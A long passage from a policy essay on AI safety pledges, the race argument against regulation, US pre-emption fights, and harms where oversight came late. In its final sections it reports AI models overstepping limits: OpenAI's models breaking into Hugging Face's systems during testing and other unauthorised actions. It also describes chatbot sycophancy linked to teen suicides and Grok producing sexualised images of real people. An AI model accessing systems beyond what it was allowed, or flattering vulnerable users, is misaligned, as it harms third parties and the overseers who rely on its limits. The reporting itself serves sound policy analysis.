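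Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of capability with required safeguards, in September 2023. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 without that commitment on 24 February 2026, and the company did explain why it dropped it.

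The company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The two-lab example predicts this when a rival has promised nothing, though a company that wants more freedom has an obvious motive to blame its competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) deleted the promise but added recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and risk reports with provision for outside review. Outsiders may therefore learn more about what Anthropic is doing but have less to hold it to. A pause now depends on the judgement of the company's leaders, according to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026).

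People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Another replied that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now regarded all such commitments as worthless.

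After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed a training run on safety grounds in November 2026. But dropping it made such pledges less useful as a signal to rivals. A competitor deciding whether to hold back needs to know what Anthropic will do next year, and Anthropic's policy can change within months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

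In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was also rewriting its voluntary Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company should revise a framework that has failed to prevent an attack, but the freedom to do so also lets it weaken one that has become inconvenient.

The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary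 shows that the best grade for safety frameworks was a B−, and that six of the nine companies got an F for plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

The institute campaigns on catastrophic risks, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades are more opinions than measurements. Its finding about pledges is easier to check against the documents. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors.

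### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government returned to voluntary promises in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). The detailed framework followed in August, but the administration kept it private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

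Outsiders can't check whether a developer keeps a promise they aren't allowed to read, but the government can. The government can also put pressure on developers that refuse to cooperate. According to the Center for American Progress, in June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. Developers aware of this may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary test.

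The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after several companies had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

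1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
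4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They left open the possibility that governments would later turn the measures into law.

If the companies do all this, it will be a real change for most of them, because the last three layers are the kind of governance that Stelling and colleagues found missing. None of the six signatories had scored above 25% for internal audit, and Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had each scored 10% or less for a board committee that oversees risk. Someone inside the company also needs the power to act on a warning. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into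 other organisations' systems (as cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find it harder to dismiss such warnings if a board committee heard them directly.

But the auditors only have to establish that the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its filter to catch half of dangerous requests, and it catches half, the filter passes. Anthropic's earlier arrangement for outside reviews had the same limitation, because it covered whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The auditors also report to the company's board, which does little to reassure competitors that the company is holding back.

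The Accord has no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It also sets no limit on the speed of development, so Gan's model predicts that the race will continue as before. No Chinese developer signed it, although three had signed the Seoul commitments. Amodei called the Accord "a start". According to Basu, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

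### From promise to law

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they let companies test different safeguards, and let lawmakers see which ones are practical, before anyone has to write a statute. Commitments can also outlast an executive order. The commitments Biden obtained in 2023 remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025.

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a promise becoming law. Anthropic published one voluntarily in 2023, other companies followed, and the Seoul signatories promised to do the same. California then required such frameworks from large frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million for each breach of their own framework, and the EU built them into its code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit these requirements. The document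 serves as the framework that California requires and as OpenAI's public summary for the EU code.

California's legislators probably could not have written that requirement as easily in 2022, when there were no frameworks to copy. But laws also lead developers to make commitments. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so the deadlines probably prompted some of the improvement that looks voluntary.

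Making promises enforceable can also make them weaker. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may" and remove any numbers. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a breach under California's law. Lawmakers can leave companies less room to weaken their promises by specifying what a framework has to contain, and the EU's code sets criteria for frameworks.

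## How the race delays the rules

Late rules encourage racing, and the race can then become a reason to delay the rules further. An official or a company warns that a rival country is about to win the race. Rules start to look like a handicap, so the government repeals or postpones them, and developers go on competing without common rules. The rival government then has a new reason to do the same.

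President Trump set out most of these steps in *Executive Order 14365*, signed on 11 December 2025. He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that its companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. He therefore told his administration to act against state AI laws.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in companies as well as governments. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI rules could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

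This shows that people use the argument. It is harder to show that the argument changes what governments do. A company that dislikes a rule for commercial reasons has an obvious motive to mention China. The EU also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but its lawmakers blamed late standards and companies' costs.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made perhaps the most developed version of the case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research and soon surpass people at nearly everything, giving the country that controlled it a decisive military advantage. He didn't think China would hold back, and he thought it could catch up by stealing American models and building power stations quickly. He also thought a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the US could use some of that lead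 to get safety right at the most dangerous moment, which neither country could do if they were neck and neck.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk was China achieving global dominance in AI. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained in January 2025 that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

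People who think AI is dangerous can still accept the argument. If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, a government may reasonably prefer to have it first, and a country that stops alone gives up its influence over how others use it. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within a few years, but also that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

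According to Abiri, the case for giving up rules depends on three premises: that a lead lasts, that rules cause enough delay to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer.

### Does a lead last?

Abiri thinks leads in AI disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity at the time and almost 12 times as much private investment.

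Methods spread through published research, leaks and people changing jobs. The price of running a model at a given level of performance also fell 280-fold in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 after a training run that cost about $6 million, although its total development costs were probably much higher.

The exam scores make the convergence look more complete than it was, because an exam can't measure the gap between the two countries' best models once both get nearly every question right. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the best American models.

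The hardware gap looks more durable. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That compares only two sites, but the cause applies across China. The country has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Abiri had argued from earlier evidence that American limits on chip exports did little to preserve a lead, partly because DeepSeek had managed with restricted chips. Epoch AI's estimate weakens that argument, though it doesn't show how much of the gap the export controls caused.

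A lead of a few months can also matter more than it used to. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, a model six months ahead would have a time horizon about 1.9 times as long as its rival's. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be about 3.2 times as long. If AI takes over most AI research, as Aschenbrenner expected, past convergence is a poor guide, because the country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and may pull further ahead.

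### How much time do rules cost?

One of the few measured delays comes from China. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months in 2023 while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. After regulators standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. The first companies to face a new rule may therefore be delayed much longer than later ones.

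Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one, which is what people who want to race care about.

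The figures on the other side also have weaknesses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Even if that is right, federal savings are weak evidence of how quickly frontier developers could train their next models. Abiri accepts that some rules are very expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank banking law added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

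What frontier AI developers spend on their own precautions may be the best indication of what a law would cost them. Requiring monitoring on the scale of OpenAI's, which took about a fifth as much computing power as running the models, would be a real burden, while requiring only incident reports would cost far less.

Suppose the American lead is six months and a new rule requires four weeks of outside testing before each deployment. If developers keep training the next model during the tests, every model is released four weeks late, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next, so the rule shortens the lead only once, by about 15%. A pause in training would keep shortening the lead until training resumed.

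The first two premises are also in tension. A country whose lead will last for years can use a few weeks of it for testing, and giving up safeguards to extend a lead achieves little if the lead will disappear within months whatever the country does. The case against rules is strongest between these extremes, when a small delay could decide who reaches some point of no return first. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly because it would leave time for safety, so he can't consistently object to every rule that takes time.

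### China's rules

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, more than two months before Biden signed the order that Sacks criticised. Companies offering such services to the public must register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

The race seems to have weakened these rules as well. An earlier draft would have required a licence for every service and a standard of accuracy that no language model could meet. Chinese regulators dropped both requirements, and Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry. Abiri points out that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. But President Xi had told officials in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies, and some scholars think he has accepted lighter rules to help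 Chinese companies compete.

The Chinese rules also cover different dangers from the ones most American safety researchers worry about. They concentrate on what chatbots tell the public. A developer could comply with them and still do little to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the rules don't apply to models it uses only internally.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese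 AI* (2026), until the government issues a final list, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The controls would burden Chinese developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China refuses all restraint. But they don't require anyone to make a model safer, and a government trying to win a race might well stop its best technology from leaving the country. American officials are wrong if they say that China doesn't regulate AI, though they can reasonably doubt that its rules would slow the development of dangerous capabilities.

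### Does arriving first make a country safer?

A country that gets a powerful AI system first can use it for defence. If the system finds flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, engineers can repair them before an enemy has a similar system. Some strategists also argue that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to start a war.

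Abiri replies that a country that hurries will create new dangers for itself. Rivals and criminals may have the same capabilities a few months later, and everyone is worse off if nobody can control the most advanced systems. Theft increases these dangers. A hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, and a country that doesn't protect its models may be paying for its rival's research. Aschenbrenner agreed that theft is a danger and wanted much stricter security at AI companies, so a rule requiring it should appeal to both sides.

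Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further than Abiri and argue that racing is in no country's interest. To see what they would have to establish, suppose a government values arriving first at 100, arriving second at *s* and a catastrophe at 0.

| What the two countries do | Chance of arriving first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50% each | 5% |
| One races alone | 70% for the one that races | 15% |
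| Both race | 50% each | 25% |

If its rival is careful, a country can expect 0.95 × (50 + 0.5*s*) from being careful too, and 0.85 × (70 + 0.3*s*) from racing. Racing is better when *s* is below about 55, whether the rival is careful or races. Yet for any *s*, both countries do worse when they both race than when they are both careful.

Below that threshold, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Critics of racing who think a country should hold back alone have to show that second place isn't too bad, or that racing adds more danger than these invented figures assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for both.

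Supporters of racing have a serious answer. For someone who expects a hostile dictatorship to use superhuman AI to rule the world, *s* is close to zero. Supporters can also accept that mutual restraint would be better but doubt that either side could verify that the other was complying. Even a government that believes its rival is making a mistake by racing must decide how to respond.

The argument that rules would let a rival country get ahead justifies much less deregulation than people use it for. It is a fairly good argument against one country stopping development for years while the other continues, but a weak one against security requirements, incident reports or a few weeks of testing. These measures shorten a country's lead only slightly and may prevent the theft or accident that would end it.

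### Federal attempts to override state laws

American states have passed AI laws, but Congress has not passed one on frontier models. Much of the fight over the race argument has therefore been about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Pre-emption can shorten regulatory lag if a strong national rule replaces 50 different ones, but it lengthens the lag if nothing replaces them.

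| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, in the budget bill | The House passed it, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 |
| November to December 2025 | Pre-emption in the annual defence bill | Republican leaders dropped it |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but not a statute |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | Congress has not enacted it |
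| 4 June 2026 | House draft with a three-year ban on some state laws | Its sponsors introduced another bill in July |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement on pre-emption | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with limited pre-emption | Its Democratic co-author has rewritten it to protect stronger state laws |

The moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Andreessen among the executives in favour. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed the amendment that removed it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium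 for Now*.

The 99 to 1 vote probably exaggerates the opposition, since it followed weeks of failed negotiation and Republican leaders revived the idea within five months. In early December, the race argument failed a second time in a Congress that the president's party controlled. The leaders dropped the idea from the defence bill because other Republicans objected, as Belanger (2025) reports in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Some critics thought states should be able to respond quickly to new risks.

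Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft national legislation, but told them not to override state laws on child safety, data centres or governments' own use of AI. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor the Federal Trade Commission can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

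States can still give way before a court decides the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits weren't necessarily the only cause, since Colorado's legislators may have wanted changes anyway. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the Commission's July proposal targeted Colorado rules the legislature had already repealed.

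The White House also pressed Republicans in Florida and Utah to drop their AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

Proposals in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws have narrowed. The June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered rules on catastrophic risk in return for a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their FRONTIER Act of July would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people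 more than the federal one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But even in the strictest of the three, the SAFE AI Act, most measures would take effect only 18 months after passage.

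It is hard to say how much of the federal delay the race argument caused. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, but Congress is slow on many subjects unrelated to China. Pre-emption may also have added delay, because combining it with safety rules gave opponents of either a reason to block both.

### Lobbying

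American companies have to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Meta reported about $24 million. These filings cover all of a company's lobbying and don't show how much it spent on AI rules or which side of a bill it took. They also exclude election spending.

Some of that spending goes through Leading the Future, a political group that supports pre-emption. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, said that differing state rules would "slow us in the race against China", according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, wants to override state laws even if Congress passes no new protections for consumers. He thinks courts can deal with any harm afterwards under existing law on fraud and defective products. Injured people could still sue, but lawsuits after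 the fact are little use against a catastrophe.

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all endorsed slowing down, and Vice President Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none had yet named a model it would delay as a result. Two months later, Anthropic delayed a training run.

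Companies that want a law may still want a weak one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim also feared that passing the bill would use up Congress's willingness to act and so delay stronger rules.

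## Harm in fields where oversight came late

AI products have already hurt people in areas that regulators were slow to oversee, from chatbots for teenagers to self-driving cars. These cases can be used to test the last step in the argument because investigators, courts or reporters have looked into why the harm happened.

### Tracing a harm to its cause

A case shows lag if people knew about the risk before the harm and no enforceable rule took effect in time to prevent it. It shows racing only if there is good evidence that the company would have gone more slowly had its rivals also held back.

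Even a case that shows both may not show that they caused the injury. Lawyers ask whether the injury would have happened anyway, and the answer is often a probability. If a missing safeguard makes an accident *k* times as likely, the chance that its absence caused a particular accident is roughly 1 − 1/*k*. That is two in three when *k* is 3 but one in three when *k* is 1.5. A civil court that requires causation to be "more likely than not" would reject the second claim. Nobody has measured *k* for any of these cases.

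| Case | Was a rule late? | Was the company racing? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and minors | Yes | Plaintiffs allege it | Only lag shown |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Yes, and regulators were slow to enforce the rules they had | It competed hard, but its main rivals were holding back | Only lag shown |
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Both shown |
| Cruise, 2023 | No | Insiders describe a rush, but not a reluctant one | Neither shown |
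| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | No direct evidence | Only lag shown |

### Chatbots and minors

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented personalities. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Nobody disputes that the boys used the chatbots heavily. Their families sued, alleging that the chatbots caused the deaths. Setzer's mother agreed to settle with Character.AI's maker and Google in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

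Both families could sue under laws that predate chatbots. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, Raine's parents accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and when the boys died, no American law specifically required a chatbot company to have a plan for users who talked about suicide.

The risk to children was publicly known by February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, another companion app, to stop using Italians' data, partly because the app had no real age checks. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, 33 months after the Italian order and 20 months after Setzer's death. California's took effect in January 2026.

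Both states require companies to look for signs that a user is suicidal and refer that user to help. California adds protections for users the company knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

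These laws might not have saved Raine. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT was already referring him to help, which is much of what the laws require. Age checks and alerts to parents might have done more. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after his parents sued.

The evidence of racing comes mostly from lawsuits. In the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Sam Altman, facing competition from other AI companies, overruled his safety team and cut months of testing for GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to one week. OpenAI has denied cutting corners on the model but admitted that the launch was stressful for staff.

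Even if the allegation is true, the hurried tests were probably not the relevant ones. Reporters described them in 2024 as tests for catastrophic misuse. A year later, OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test before deployment for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A longer round of the same tests could easily have missed the problem.

Other developers overlooked the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most safety frameworks cover problems such as false or toxic answers, but leave out harms that develop over a long relationship with a chatbot. It describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues analyzed more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community of Replika users. They found that chatbots contributed to self-harm, harassment and verbal abuse, sometimes because users trusted the chatbot and went along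 with it.

A company also has a reason to make a chatbot hard to stop using even without rivals. The founders of Character.AI left Google after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there, so a large competitor's caution did not restrain them. The case that racing contributed to the harm would be much stronger if internal messages showed that OpenAI had wanted more time for GPT-4o but released it sooner because of a rival's launch date.

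### Grok's sexualised images

On 29 December 2025, xAI launched an image-editing feature for its chatbot Grok, according to PPC Land (2026). Anyone with an account on Elon Musk's social network X could use it, and many people asked it to undress real women and children in photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. These estimates represent 65% and 41% of posts respectively, so both imply a total of about 4.5 million. They differ on how many were sexualised, partly because the newspaper counted only images of women and was deliberately conservative.

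These are researchers' estimates, not a court's findings. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. His company, now called SpaceXSI, says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

Several rules already applied. Sexual abuse images of children were illegal long before Grok. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, and to send the European Commission a separate assessment before deploying a feature with a critical impact on those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did so (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual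 risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Other rules had been passed but had not yet taken effect. In June 2025, the British Parliament passed a law making it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers brought the offence into force only after the scandal. An American law of May 2025 gave platforms a year before they had to remove such images on request. The European Commission had no direct power over Grok itself because the AI Act was not yet fully in force, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*.

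| Response | Date in 2026 | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British regulator, opens an investigation | 12 January | 14 |
| European Commission opens an investigation | 26 January | 28 |
| Amsterdam court orders a halt | 26 March | 87 |
| Ofcom starts deciding whether X broke the law | By 14 October | 289 |
| Virginia and Oregon sue | 23 November | 329 |
| EU ban on such AI systems applies | 2 December | 338 |

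Grok made all of the estimated three million images before the first of these responses, so only a rule that applied before launch could have prevented them.

Later action still mattered because the problem continued. X told Ofcom in mid-January that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press, xAI's lawyers argued in Amsterdam that the company had had strict safeguards since 20 January, but the court found reasonable doubt about whether they worked. The court threatened penalties of €100,000 a day. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented.

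The evidence that xAI was under competitive pressure is unusually good. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Grok had trailed ChatGPT badly in the app stores. Musk promoted a new measure of success, the seconds users spent talking to the chatbot, and xAI loosened its limits on sexual material. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that its tools could make illegal images of children. One worker on the image generator had seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

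For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at rivals had dozens. Herald Business reports about six at the end of the year. The carelessness did not obviously hurt the business, at least at first. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December.

Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards "to push its lagging product". If he is right, xAI was competing but not quite racing, because the biggest AI companies already had strict limits on editing pictures of real people and xAI gained users by offering what they refused to. In the two-lab game, xAI would be the lab that cuts corners while its rival is careful. Nothing suggests that it would have welcomed a rule binding everyone. Musk may have wanted looser limits anyway, since he had marketed Grok as edgier than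 other chatbots from the start.

An earlier rule would probably have prevented much of this harm, because the safeguards were neither new nor difficult and other companies used them. But Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban, given that X had apparently ignored the law it already had. One advantage of the ban is that a regulator can test a product directly for violations, even if the platform leaves it out of its own risk report.

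### Automated driving

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but does not write rules, reported in November 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. It had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and the one on board that night, whose job was to take over if needed, was looking at her phone.

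The board named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. This is the only one of these cases in which an official investigation has found that weak oversight contributed to a death.

A stricter rule was clearly feasible, because California required a permit to test self-driving cars. In December 2016, it revoked the registration of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had no permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them. Federal regulators only invited developers to publish safety assessments, and did not order companies to report crashes until June 2021, 39 months after Herzberg died.

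In 2016 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, explained the company's hurry by saying that it would cease to matter if another company was first to offer a cheaper or better driverless service. This is close to the definition of racing, because Uber's business ran on human drivers and it would have had little reason to rush without competitors building driverless cars. However, Kalanick had left by the time of the crash, and the board did not investigate whether competition led Uber to remove the second employee.

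California's rule probably would not have saved Herzberg by itself, since a permit did not require a second person in the car. A rule requiring companies to check whether their safety drivers were watching the road would have had a much better chance.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

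California already required a permit, and it suspended Cruise's 22 days after the dragging. Cruise had not properly told regulators about the dragging, and it later admitted filing a false report. Regulators lacked information, and a newer statute would not necessarily have fixed that. Company insiders told reporters that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had put speed ahead of safety in his rivalry with Waymo, Google's sister company. But he seems to have wanted to dominate the market, and there is no sign that he would have preferred a slower pace if Waymo had agreed to one.

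Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but the rules still vary by state and some have had basic gaps. In California, police who saw a driverless car break a traffic law had no driver to ticket and, until July 2026, no formal way to cite the company. Germany passed a national law on driverless vehicles in 2021. Britain passed one in 2024, but its government did not plan to bring the whole law into force until 2027.

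### AI agents outside their limits

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The known harm is modest. OODA Loop (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with public models. The two companies agree on the main facts, but these are their own accounts. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that neither had disclosed the exact date of the attack and that executives elsewhere were demanding more detail.

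The breach was one of several such incidents. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI had trouble with US government websites in September.

No rule clearly covered the July breach. Laws against hacking generally require intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The EU's AI Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and the AI Office could not enforce the Act's duties on frontier developers until August. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, but its definitions centre on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the breach may fall outside them.

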